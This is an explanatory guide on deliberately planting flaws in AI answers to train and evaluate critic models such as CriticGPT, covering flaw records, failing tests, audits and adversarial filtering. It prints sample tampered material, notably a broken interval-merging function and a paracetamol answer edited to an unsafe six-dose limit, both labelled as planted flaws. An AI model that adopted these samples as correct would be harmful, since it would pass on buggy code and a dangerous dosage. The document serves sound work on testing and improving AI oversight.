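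In a program that sends invoices in batches of 50, a good planted bug makes the program process only full batches. It still works for 100 or 200 customers, the sort of numbers people choose for a test. With 120 customers, the last 20 never receive an invoice and no error appears. Removing a closing bracket is a bad planted bug because the program will not start and an error message immediately shows why.

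Suppose somebody asks a factual question, such as how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take. The original answer says two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses. A good planted flaw changes "four times" to "six times". This looks right because six doses four hours apart fit into 24 hours, but it allows 6 grams a day when the usual limit is 4, and an overdose can damage the liver. Changing the year the drug first went on sale would be a bad flaw to plant, because hardly anyone would notice it and it would make no difference to the person asking.

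BUMP contains a good and a bad example of flaws planted in human-written summaries. One summary reports that the footballer Jordan Henderson "has signed" a new five-year contract, and a worker changed this to "is considering signing". The edit is short and plausible, and it turns the article's main news into something that has not happened yet. In another summary, about a married couple named Claire Nugent and Nigel Morter, a worker replaced Claire Nugent with "Tim Horton". This is an error, but the name appears nowhere in the article, so a reader can catch it by comparing names, without following the story.

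## Documenting a flaw and proving it is real

After planting a flaw, a contractor describes in a flaw record where the flaw is, what goes wrong and how to demonstrate it. The contractor understands the flaw best just after making the edit. Months later, somebody else may have to rely on the record to judge whether a critique found the flaw.

OpenAI has said that contractors wrote an explanation of each bug for CriticGPT, but it has published little else about what the records contained. The other fields below come from related projects or record what a checker is bound to ask about.

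### The fields of a flaw record

The contractor records the flaw's location as a short quotation from the tampered answer, with a line number if the answer is code. The quotation is more reliable because line numbers change when someone reformats the file.

The explanation describes the problem to a reader who has never seen the original answer. CriticGPT's contractors wrote it as if they had caught the bug in code review. "I removed the call to max" would be a poor explanation, because a reviewer sees only the current code and has to say what it does wrong. Saunders and colleagues similarly told labelers to make one specific point in each critique of a summary and to avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better".

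An explanation in this form can become the gold critique with little rewriting. Raters can also read it when they judge whether another critique mentions the bug. The explanations can be short. The CriticGPT training data contains about one human-written critique per tampered answer, averaging 126 tokens, or roughly 90 words. Model-written critiques of the same code averaged 310 tokens.

A written explanation also helps a developer tell whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. For *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects, each in a copy of their software toolkit. The "co-lead" review, one of several checks, rejected 46 of the copies. A language model compared the stated reason for each rejection with the planted defect and found that they matched in 44 cases. Without a description of each defect,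 the researchers would have had to count all 46 rejections as catches.

The next fields hold the evidence. For code, this is an input that exposes the flaw, the result the program should give and the result it actually gives. The expected result has to follow from the user's request, since the original answer may be wrong. For a summary or a factual answer, the evidence is a passage from the source that contradicts the false statement or contains the missing information.

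The contractor then records the flaw's severity and category. The four-step scale from 2022, which runs from minor to critical, would work for severity. Saunders and colleagues sorted flaws in summaries into missing information, incorrect information, poor writing and "other". Code needs different categories. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, assigns each bug to one of eleven classes that its makers had seen in real bug reports. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses real defects, labels each one by category, impact and severity. It focuses on defects that people can verify and leaves style to other tools.

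The record should include complete copies of the original answer and the flawed one. A program can compare them and list every changed line, which reveals any accidental edits. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, kept a clean version of each file beside the one with planted defects and used the differences as the answer key. The researchers later rescored all 72 results from that key alone, and every verdict stayed the same. The record should also include the user's question and the contractor's ID, so that a developer can find the rest of a contractor's work if some of it turns out to be bad.

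### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that takes a list of intervals, each written as [start, end], and merges the ones that overlap. The model gives this answer:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            last = merged[-1]
            last[1] = max(last[1], end)
        else:
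            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by their starting points and goes through them in order. If an interval overlaps the last merged one, the function keeps the larger of the two end points. Otherwise it adds the interval to the list as a new entry. The contractor changes line 6:

```diff
-            last[1] = max(last[1], end)
+            last[1] = end
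```

The tampered function always takes the newer end point. Both versions return 1, 6 for [[1, 3], [2, 6]], the kind of example people tend to try first. For [[1, 10], [2, 3]], the original returns 1, 10 but the tampered version returns 1, 3. If the intervals were meetings in a calendar, the tampered function would show seven busy hours as free.

The completed record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
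|---|---|
| Question | Write a Python function that merges overlapping intervals |
| Location | Line 6: `last[1] = end` |
| Explanation | When two intervals overlap, this line replaces the end of the earlier one with the end of the later one, even if that makes the merged interval shorter. A short interval inside a long one therefore cuts the long one off. The line should keep whichever end is larger. |
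| Input that exposes the flaw | `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]` |
| Expected result | `[[1, 10]]`, because the second interval lies inside the first |
| Actual result | `[[1, 3]]` |
| Severity | Major: the function loses data on ordinary input and gives no error |
| Category | Logic error |
| Original answer | Complete function, with `last[1] = max(last[1], end)` in line 6 |
| Tampered answer | Complete function, with `last[1] = end` in line 6 |
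| Contractor | Identifier of the person who made the edit |
| Status | Tampered: never use as an example of a good answer |

The explanation does not mention the edit or the original answer, so a reviewer could post it unchanged as a comment on the tampered code.

### Edits that change nothing

Some edits look harmful but have no effect. For example, a contractor might change the original interval function to sort only by starting point, hoping that this will put intervals with the same start in the wrong order. It may well do that, but line 6 keeps the larger end point whatever the order, so the function returns the same results as before.

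Software testers face this problem in mutation testing, where they make many small changes to a program and check whether its tests detect them. A changed program that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite research that puts the share of equivalent mutants at 4% to 39%. The changes in mutation testing usually follow fixed patterns, so a contractor who understands the program should make fewer changes that have no effect.

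No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Automatic filters can remove some equivalent mutants (edited programs that behave the same as the original), but according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), others will inevitably remain. A developer who pays for planted bugs can largely avoid the problem by rejecting any edit that comes without a failing test. This will also exclude some real bugs, such as those that appear only when two processes happen to interfere with each other. The contractor could submit other evidence of these bugs for someone to review by hand.

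The test has to pass on the original answer and fail on the tampered one. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes the same idea in research on bug fixing, where it is known as the fail-to-pass criterion. For the interval function, one line is enough:

```python
assert merge([[1, 10], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 10]]
```

The test must also fail because of the planted bug, not an unrelated error. If the contractor accidentally misspells a variable, every test will fail, including the one written for the planted bug. *WitnessGym* (2026), in which a model plants the bugs, gives the model a test command that it may not alter and requires the command to fail because of the planted bug. The model also may not edit the tests unless the task explicitly allows it. The same rules would suit human contractors.

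A valid test may still reveal only part of the damage. If someone adds [4, 12] to the intervals in the example, the tampered function returns [[1, 3], [4, 12]] instead of the single interval [1, 12], an error the one-line test would never show. A test is good evidence that a flaw exists, but someone still has to check that the explanation describes the cause correctly.

### How HumanEvalFix tied bugs to tests

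*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) published HumanEvalFix, a set of hand-planted bugs based on HumanEval. HumanEval is a collection of 164 short programming problems with correct solutions and unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a function returns. The solutions were not answers from a chat model. One of the researchers, not a contractor, planted one bug in every solution in each of six languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust), making 984 bugs in all. Each buggy function still runs but returns a wrong result that fails at least one unit test.

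One function takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the account balance ever falls below zero. The researcher changed the check from "less than zero" to "equal to zero". With the transactions 1, 2, −4 and 5, the balance goes from 1 to 3 to −1 to 4. It falls below zero but never equals zero, so the buggy function misses the overdraft.

Another function computes the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. In the last step, the buggy version divides by the mean instead of the count. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 1.6 instead of 1.0. But for 2, 3 and 4, both versions return the same result, because there are three numbers and their mean is also three. A contractor who tried only that input would conclude that the edit had done nothing.

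HumanEval's tests existed before anyone planted these bugs, so nobody could have written them to fit a particular bug. Ordinary ChatGPT answers rarely come with tests. A contractor who plants a bug in such an answer has to write the test too, and if they have misunderstood the task, the bug and the test will both contain the same misunderstanding.

The researchers also recorded each bug's type. Of the 164 bugs in each language, 33 leave out necessary code, 31 add harmful code, and 100 use the wrong value, operator, variable or function. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, repaired 14 of the 25 Python bugs with a wrong operator but only 12 of the 31 with harmful extra code. These samples are small and the model is long out of date, but recording each bug's type allows the same comparison for any critic.

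Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the test requirement to automatic edits in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They replaced operators in HumanEval solutions with their opposites, such as plus with minus, and kept only the altered programs that failed a test. Discarding the programs that passed every test is reasonable, because the change may be harmless or the tests may be too weak to expose the flaw.

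Once a test has failed, a model can draft the explanation. In *BugPilot* (2025), AI agents introduced the bugs, and a language model wrote a bug report from the output of the failed tests. That output shows the symptom, such as a function returning 1, 3 instead of 1, 10. A contractor who planted the bug also knows the cause, which is more useful in a critique.

### When the tampered answer is still acceptable

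An edit can change what a program does and still leave a good answer. Suppose the contractor changes "<=" to "<" in line 4 of the original interval function. Given [[1, 3], [3, 5]], the function now returns both intervals instead of merging them into 1, 5. A test that expects 1, 5 will pass on the original and fail on the tampered version. But the user asked only for overlapping intervals to be merged and did not say whether intervals that merely touch count as overlapping, so either result is acceptable and the edit is not a flaw.

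A second reader has to check the contractor's expected result against the user's request, because running more tests will not reveal a mistake in the test itself. The reader should first see only the question and the input meant to expose the flaw, and write down what the result should be. If they see the contractor's expected result before doing this, they may just agree with it. If the two results differ, a third person can decide between them, or the developer can drop the item.

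*Defects4C* (2025), a collection of real bugs in C and C++ programs, shows why such checks are worthwhile even when the evidence looks strong. Each candidate was a code change that appeared to fix a bug, together with related tests. Two annotators, each with at least five years of programming experience, independently examined half of the collection and discussed their disagreements, and an arbitrator made the final decision. Some of the supposed fixes turned out to add features or change the output format.

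A second reader can also try to diagnose the flaw without seeing the record. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), three outside experts tried this on all 65 planted performance problems before the researchers put them in the final benchmark. A flaw that the reader finds is almost certainly real, but one they miss may just be well hidden, so a miss is not enough reason to reject it. The reader should see the record afterwards and say whether they accept it.

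In summaries, a planted statement may turn out to be true. The requirement to quote a contradicting source passage is meant to prevent this, because a contractor will notice if there isn't one. The second reader should also search the rest of the source, since a later paragraph may support the planted statement.

One of the edited news summaries in BUMP may not contain a real error. The original summary says that St Louis "was hit" by flash floods, and a worker changed this to "pummeled". Ma and colleagues, who checked every edit by hand, corrected this one's error type but still counted it as an error. The article reports that floods "descended on St Louis" as storms "pummeled" the middle of the country, so most readers would probably accept the edited summary. If the worker had been required to quote a passage contradicting it, they would have struggled to find one.

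Some false statements don't contradict the source because the source doesn't mention the subject. The contractor can then write "not in the source" and list the search terms they tried. This is enough if the task was to summarise the source faithfully. If the user asked a general factual question, the contractor needs to quote a reliable reference and give its date, because the correct answer may change over time.

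### Spot audits

Having a second reader check every flaw may cost too much. A developer can instead check a random sample and use it to estimate how many records in the collection are bad.

*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,457 real bugs from software projects, lists ways a record can be wrong: there may be no defect, the defect may not be at the stated location, or the description may contradict the code. For planted flaws, the auditor should also run the test on both versions of the answer and confirm that the expected result follows from the question.

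If the auditor checks n randomly chosen records and finds no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If a share p of all records is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher error rate, a sample with no bad records would turn up less than 5% of the time.

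A clean sample of 100 records therefore puts the error rate below about 3%, and a clean sample of 300 puts it below about 1%. In a collection the size of CriticGPT's, with roughly 7,300 tampered answers, a 1% error rate would still mean about 73 bad records.

The rule applies only if the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the sample contains one bad record, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. A developer would be wrong to correct that record and then report a clean sample, because the correction does not improve the records outside the sample.

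Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In tampering, one contractor's work can be treated as a subgroup. Three hundred clean records from 30 contractors are good evidence about the whole collection, but ten clean records from one contractor are weak evidence about that person's work. The rule is inexact for samples this small, and the exact calculation allows an error rate of up to 26%. Checking a new contractor, or one whose work looks odd, therefore requires a larger sample of that person's records.

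A clean audit is also weaker evidence if the auditor tends to miss bad records. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an auditor notices only half of the bad records, the limit doubles to 6/n.

PROBE shows how much auditors can disagree. An AI agent reviewed all 2,457 bugs and rejected 209 (8.5%). The researchers then checked a sample of 100 by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts. They rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, but they agreed on only 6 of these rejections, so 23 bugs were rejected by at least one of them. The researchers didn't choose the sample purely at random, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. They do suggest that a single check, by a person or a model, can miss many bad records.

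There is no published error rate for CriticGPT's planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that more experienced reviewers checked randomly chosen tasks, a median of 14% per contractor, but these tasks were comparisons of critiques. Contractors wrote down the reasons for their ratings to help the reviewers. The figure doesn't show how often anyone checked the bugs themselves, or how many tasks failed the review. In the 2022 experiment with misleading summaries, Saunders and colleagues assumed that the labelers' intended critiques were valid.

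A percentage is also the wrong way to set the size of an audit. If a contractor completes 200 tasks and a reviewer checks 14% of them, or 28, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% even if the reviewer finds no errors. If the contractor completes 2,000 tasks, a clean check of 14% lowers that upper limit to about 1%.

### Keeping tampered answers out of ordinary training data

A well-made tampered answer looks almost exactly like a good answer, so storing it carelessly is dangerous. If someone copies it into a chat model's training data, the model will learn to write the planted bug. This could easily happen at a company like OpenAI, where the original answers came from ChatGPT's training data and each tampered answer is paired with the same question as its original.

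The simplest precaution is to store tampered answers separately and let only the people working on the critic open them. Each answer also needs its own label, because someone may copy the answer without the flaw record. The label should be in a separate data field. If the code contained a comment such as "tampered", the critic would learn to look for the comment instead of the bug.

Labels can still get lost, so the ordinary training process should accept only answers that someone has marked as suitable. If it accepted everything not marked as tampered, a tampered answer that had lost its label would get in. A developer can also search each new training set for copies of tampered answers. The search should allow for small differences in spacing and variable names, but it will then also find the original answers, so someone must look at the lines the contractor changed to tell the two apart.

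Saunders and colleagues trained a model on texts that contained a passage, a question, an answer and a critique, in that order. A language model normally learns to predict every word in such a text, so it would have learned to write the faulty answer as well as the critique. To prevent this, the researchers masked the passage, question and answer, which means they left them out of the calculation that adjusts the model. The model could still read the answer, but it learned to write only the critique.

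Tampered code can do harm even if nobody trains on it. Dinh and colleagues had a small code-writing model complete partial programs. When the partial program was correct, 54.9% of the completed programs passed their tests. When it contained one reversed operator, only 3.1% passed, compared with 9.3% when the model was given no partial program. Current models are much better at detecting such bugs, but tampered code is still a bad example to include in a prompt.

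Publishing a collection creates a different risk, because other developers may gather it from the internet without its labels. HumanEvalFix has some protection because it is built on HumanEval problems, which many developers already remove from their training data to keep them as a fair test. Muennighoff and colleagues chose those problems partly for this reason, but they warn that the protection may not hold for every model. A new collection has no such protection unless its publisher gives other developers a way to recognise it, such as a unique string of characters in every file, stored outside the answers.

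## Testing whether a flaw is hard to spot

A failing test proves that a planted bug is real, but not that a reviewer would have trouble finding it. The contractor can't easily judge the difficulty because they already know where the bug is. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors try each bug on a critic model, which had to miss it in at least one of three critiques. Critiques of the same code can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. This is a form of adversarial collection, in which people look for flaws that a current model does not reliably catch.

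The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule. They still report that adversarial collection made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both them and the critics to find, but they give no figures. They replaced the critic twice during the several months of collection. Contractors tested much of the training data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT.

### What one miss in three lets through

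Suppose each of the three critiques independently catches a particular bug with probability p. The bug passes if at least one critique misses it, which happens with probability 1 − p³. A stricter rule would accept the bug only if all three miss it, which happens with probability (1 − p)³.

| Chance that one critique catches the bug | Passes if at least one of three misses it | Passes if all three miss it |
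|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

The CriticGPT rule is lenient and mainly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. A bug that the critic catches half the time will usually pass, and so will more than a quarter of the bugs that it catches nine times out of ten. If the critic catches half of the contractors' bugs 50% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, only 14% of the easier bugs pass, and their share of the collection falls from a half to about a seventh.

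The stricter rule would select much harder bugs, but it would waste most of the contractors' work. If the critic catches each bug 90% of the time, contractors would have to plant about a thousand bugs for every one accepted, compared with about four under the lenient rule.

Passing the test doesn't make a bug harder to catch. If the critic has an 80% chance of catching each bug in a batch, about half the bugs will pass, and the critic will still catch 80% of those in a new review. A developer who calculated the catch rate from the three original critiques would get only 59%, because the test has removed every bug that all three caught. Measuring the catch rate therefore requires new critiques.

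A contractor can also get around the rule by rerunning the critic on the same code until one of the critiques happens to miss the bug. If each critique has a 90% chance of catching the bug, five rounds of three critiques will include at least one miss 79% of the time. To prevent this, software could run the critic once on each version of the code and keep the result. Someone else should also review unclear cases, since a contractor who wants to finish the task has a reason to decide that a vague critique missed the bug.

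### Edits that pass because nothing is wrong

A critic usually has nothing to report about a harmless edit, so the edit looks like a very subtle bug. Suppose contractors make 1,000 edits, of which 50 (5%) are not real flaws, and an edit passes the test if the critic misses it in at least one of three independent tries. If the critic never flags the 50 harmless edits and catches each of the 950 real bugs 80% of the time, all 50 harmless edits pass, along with about 464 real bugs. Harmless edits then make up 9.7% of the edits that pass, up from 5% of the original set.

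A stronger critic or a stricter rule raises the share of accepted edits that are false. If the critic catches real bugs 99% of the time, only about 28 of them pass, and 64% of the accepted edits are false. If the critic catches 80% but all three critiques have to miss the bug, about eight real bugs pass and the false share is 87%. These figures assume that the critic never flags a false edit, which is an exaggeration because critics do sometimes report problems that don't exist. Even if the critic flagged each false edit half the time, the false share in the original example would still rise to 8.6%.

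A developer therefore has to check validity after the filter. An audit of the edits as contractors first made them could correctly measure a 5% error rate, while the rate in the finished collection would be nearly twice as high. Automatic tests can run before the filter because they cost little to run, but the second reader and any random audit should check the edits that passed it.

The starting share of false flaws may be much higher than 5% if nobody requires evidence. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the output of Poison Fountain, a project that offers what it calls poisoned training data. Annotators read 322 of its documents, about half of them code, and found a defect in only 68%. People may not have planted these errors by hand, but the result shows that many documents can turn out sound even when the stated aim is to corrupt them.

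The best evidence from human writers comes from an older project that did not involve editing AI answers. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), Mechanical Turk workers wrote statements that were definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. They tried to make a model choose the wrong category, and after every attempt they saw the probability the model gave each one. They had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. For a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, one worker wrote "The lamppost was stationary", which the model did not classify as definitely correct.

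Two other people then judged each statement that had fooled the model, and a third judged it if they disagreed. The model's answer differed from the worker's for 18.5% of all statements, but the judges confirmed the worker's answer for only 9.5% of the total. So about half of the apparent successes were mistakes by the worker or too doubtful to use.

The confirmed share also fell from 62% in the first round to 49% in the second, when workers faced a stronger model. The stronger model is a likely reason, since both rounds used passages from Wikipedia, although the workers also had more attempts in the second round. Even among the confirmed statements, an expert considered 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. Planted bugs with good tests should be confirmed more often, because whether a program fails a test is less debatable than whether a statement follows from a passage.

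Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only if a statement fooled the model and other people confirmed it. The same rule makes sense for planted flaws, because a bonus based only on beating the critic would reward harmless edits.

### Hard for which critic?

A bug that one critic misses may be easy for another to find. In *Adversarial NLI*, workers wrote statements to fool the model BERT in the first round and versions of another model, RoBERTa, in the next two. The researchers later trained RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, on statements from all three rounds and tested both on statements they had held back. RoBERTa did better on the first round, with 73.8% correct against 67.6%. XLNet did slightly better on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa, with 50.7% against 48.9% in the second and 48.3% against 44.4% in the third. Some of the difficulty was evidently specific to the model that workers had tried to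 fool.

Nie and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single version. All the versions still had the same design. A developer could go further and test planted bugs against critics from different companies.

Replacing the model also changes how hard the work is and what people write. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and the average time per confirmed success rose from about three minutes to six. In the first round, 38% of a sample of successful statements depended on numbers, often dates or ages. By the third round, that share had fallen by more than half, though the passages also came from more varied sources and contained fewer numbers.

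The critic changed twice during the CriticGPT collection, so "missed at least once in three" did not describe the same difficulty throughout. A bug that ChatGPT missed could have been easy for CriticGPT to find. The flaw record should therefore name the version of the critic and include its three critiques. When the developer has a better critic, they can run it on the old bugs to see which are still hard to spot.

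### Neither too easy nor too hard

The CriticGPT rule removes bugs that are too easy but sets no limit on how hard a bug can be. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues at Siemens set both a lower and an upper limit on difficulty in a 1994 study comparing methods of testing software, *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*. Ten people planted faults by hand in seven human-written C programs of 141 to 512 lines. They drew on their experience of real programs and mostly didn't know what faults the others had planted. Most faults changed a single line.

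Each program had a pool of between about 1,000 and 5,500 test cases. The researchers ran every faulty version on the whole pool and kept a fault only if between 3 and 350 test cases detected it. Faults that every testing method would find, or that none would, could not help compare the methods. The researchers kept 130 faults and dropped more than 55 as too hard to detect and more than 113 as too easy.

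More than half of the faults therefore fell outside the band, even though the people planting them were trying to be realistic. This is a good reason to measure difficulty rather than trust an editor's opinion. The limits were rough, since 350 test cases are about a third of the smallest pool but only 6% of the largest.

Selecting for difficulty can make planted faults harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared the Siemens faults with 38 faults that people had found while testing and using a program from the European Space Agency. On average, 14% of test cases detected a real fault, but only 3.5% detected a Siemens fault. Andrews and colleagues attribute this partly to the removal of easy faults and partly to how hard it probably is for people to judge whether a fault will be easy to detect.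 They warn that experiments on the Siemens programs make testing methods look less effective than they are. The size of the gap may not be typical, because all of the real faults came from one program, which was also much larger than the others. Still, for planted bugs selected because they got past a critic, the critic's catch rate is similarly not an estimate of its catch rate on natural flaws.

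Software researchers still screen faults for difficulty. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) rejected the standard faults supplied with five programs as too easy, because tests detected them 60% of the time on average. It used automatically generated faults instead, leaving out duplicates and any that did not change the program's behaviour.

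A developer could use a band for AI critics too, by accepting a bug only if one or two of the three critiques catch it. A bug with catch rate p then passes with probability 3p(1 − p). At a catch rate of 80%, that is 48%, almost the same as under the CriticGPT rule. But an edit that the critic never flags can't pass, so this rule would reject all 50 false flaws in the earlier example.

But the band also excludes many of the hardest real bugs. A bug that the critic catches 10% of the time would pass only 27% of the time. The developer could keep these bugs by sending every edit that all three critiques missed to a second reader. In the example of 1,000 edits, that reader would receive about 58, 50 of them false, instead of searching for the same 50 among more than 500. The developer would still need to audit a random sample of the other accepted bugs, because a critic may occasionally "catch"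 a false flaw by making the same mistake as the contractor.

### Traces of the edit

A planted flaw can pass every difficulty test and still teach a critic to recognise traces of editing instead of bugs. The critic would then do well on tampered answers but badly on flaws that occur naturally.

To look for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, classifiers that predict whether code has been tampered with. These were language models trained on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. The training data also included good and bad code from many other sources, in whatever mixture gave the best results. Half the programs in the test had been tampered with, so guessing would be right half the time. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size.

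The weak results from small models are reassuring, because even a small model should be able to detect crude traces of editing, such as an odd comment or unusual spacing. Larger models did better, but the discriminator's accuracy alone doesn't show why. They may have understood the code well enough to notice the bugs, as a critic should, or they may have picked up subtler signs of editing.

The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in these cases, so they were evidently not relying only on what the discriminator had learned to recognise. More generally, the discriminator's scores did not predict the critics' performance well, which makes them a poor measure of how subtle a bug is.

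The results also bear on whether models can detect a poor answer without being able to identify what is wrong with it, a question Saunders and colleagues had raised. The researchers had hoped that a discriminator would reveal problems a model can detect but leaves out of its critiques. Because critics often succeeded where the discriminator failed, the researchers tentatively concluded that it could not reveal them.

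A more direct test would be to have contractors make harmless edits to some answers, such as rewriting a loop in an equivalent way. If a discriminator flagged these edits as often as planted bugs, it would be detecting editing rather than bugs. The comparison should also include both the original and tampered versions of each answer with a planted bug. Otherwise, a discriminator could exploit the difference in average length between tampered and unmodified answers without learning anything about bugs.

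Nie and colleagues trained a model to judge statements without seeing the passages they referred to. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, but the model scored 71% on an older collection called SNLI because the wording of the statements gave away the answers. People may, for example, use "not" more often when they write something false. On *Adversarial NLI* the score fell from 50% in the first round to 43% in the third, so the clues were weaker but had not disappeared. The researchers also reserved some workers for the test set, so that a model could not score well by learning their habits. This made little difference, which suggests that such habits were not a serious problem.

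People can also look for traces. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model, not human editors, to plant contradictions in published AI research papers. They asked people to rate how naturally 50 of the altered passages read. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but in 34% the sentences did not fit together well. The researchers point out that a contradiction can disrupt the flow of a passage even if a person writes it, so some of this awkwardness may be inseparable from the flaw.

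### A reader who does not know about the bug

The most direct way to test whether a flaw is hard to spot is to have a second reader review the answer without seeing the flaw record. This also helps confirm that the flaw is real. Testing the flaw on a critic is convenient, but critics are meant to help people, and a bug that is hard for a model to find may be obvious to a person.

Software engineers have long planted faults to measure how good their testing is. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) explains that a team can plant faults without telling its testers and use the share they find as the measure. To measure how hard the faults are to spot instead, a developer has to use reviewers of known ability and see which faults they miss.

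OpenAI's contractors reviewed tampered code in this way, but the researchers used the reviews to compare people with critics, not to decide which bugs to keep. Filtering bugs this way would have been slow, since the median review took about 50 minutes. A single review also gives little evidence of how hard a bug is to spot, because a reader may miss an easy bug through inattention or find a hard one by luck. For most collections, it would make sense to have a blind reader check a random sample and to run a critic on everything.

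Testing a bug on both people and the critic is more useful than doing either test alone. If a person misses a bug that the critic always catches, the bug shows how a critic can help, but the critic has little to learn from it. If the critic misses a bug that people find at once, the bug may be excellent training material, because the critic can't yet catch it and a contractor can easily confirm that it is real. If both miss the bug, the developer can rely only on the flaw record and should check it with particular care.

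### Whether people can still beat current models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether contractors can still plant flaws that the best models of 2026 miss. The CriticGPT results and the best-known model results on the planted errors in MEDEC both date from 2024. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that two models now far out of date, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, were right about 70% of the time when judging whether a medical text contained an error.

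AI code reviewers still miss some naturally occurring bugs, which contractors could imitate. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 proposed code changes containing bugs that people had found and fixed. The reviewers missed more than 20% of these bugs. They had more trouble with less severe bugs and with those that required considering distant parts of the code.

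In *PROBE*, ten models searched whole software projects, and the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, so the low figure partly reflects a difference in what models and people look for. The models tended to find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison. The maintainers more often fixed code that handled only some of its possible inputs, or errors in the functions a project offers to other programs.

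These results suggest that changing "<" to "<=", probably the first edit many contractors would think of, is no longer a promising way to get a flaw past a critic. A better candidate would be a function that looks up a customer's unpaid bills and returns an empty list if the database is unavailable. The function looks tidy, and so does the code in another file that closes an account when the list is empty. A reviewer has to read both to see that a database failure could close the account of someone who owes money.

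The evidence from errors in prose is less clear. The best reviewing system in the study by Teo and colleagues used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 and found more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims. It did much worse on real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, identifying the stated reason in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar complaint counted. The comparison is not fair, because most of the withdrawn papers were about mathematics or physics, which the system was not designed for. Still, unlike the Siemens faults, these planted errors had not been filtered to remove easy ones, and they seem to have been easier to find than real errors.

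*Anti-AI in the Wild* gives another sign that models can misjudge deliberately corrupted material. Six language models labeled the Poison Fountain documents using the same written criteria as the human annotators. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 among the annotators and 0.16 to 0.57 between the models and the annotators. These scores don't distinguish between defects the models missed and defects they reported but the annotators rejected.

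The length and difficulty of the original answer probably matter more now than in 2024. A one-page program has little room for a bug that depends on distant parts of the code. If a current critic catches 99% of the bugs in such programs, contractors would have to plant about 34 bugs to get one that passes even the lenient rule.

Another option is to use harder tasks. McAleese and colleagues also tried their critics on competition programming problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code. The wrong solutions contained ChatGPT's own errors, not planted ones. The critics did not significantly help, because they could not find the bugs either. Code of this kind is already hard to check, but a contractor has to understand it well enough to plant a bug they can explain.

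## Turning tampered answers into training data

After the checks, a developer has a question, an original answer, a tampered answer and a contractor's explanation of the flaw. To train a model on this material, the developer has to arrange it into examples, each with an input and a target. A single pair of original and tampered answers can supply at least four kinds of example, which suit different models.

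### Four kinds of example from one pair

The interval function from the sample flaw record illustrates all four. The contractor changed line 6 from `last[1] = max(last[1], end)` to `last[1] = end`, so when a short interval lies inside a long one, the merged interval ends where the short one does.

In a critique demonstration, the critic reads the question and the tampered answer, and the target is the contractor's explanation, attached to a quotation of line 6. Training makes each token of the explanation more probable by reducing the sum of −log p(cₜ) over the explanation, where cₜ is the token in position t and p(cₜ) is the probability the critic gives it after reading the question, the answer and the earlier tokens. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by this kind of imitation and warn that it is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Planted flaws relax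 this limit somewhat, since contractors can explain a bug they planted even if they would never have found it in a review.

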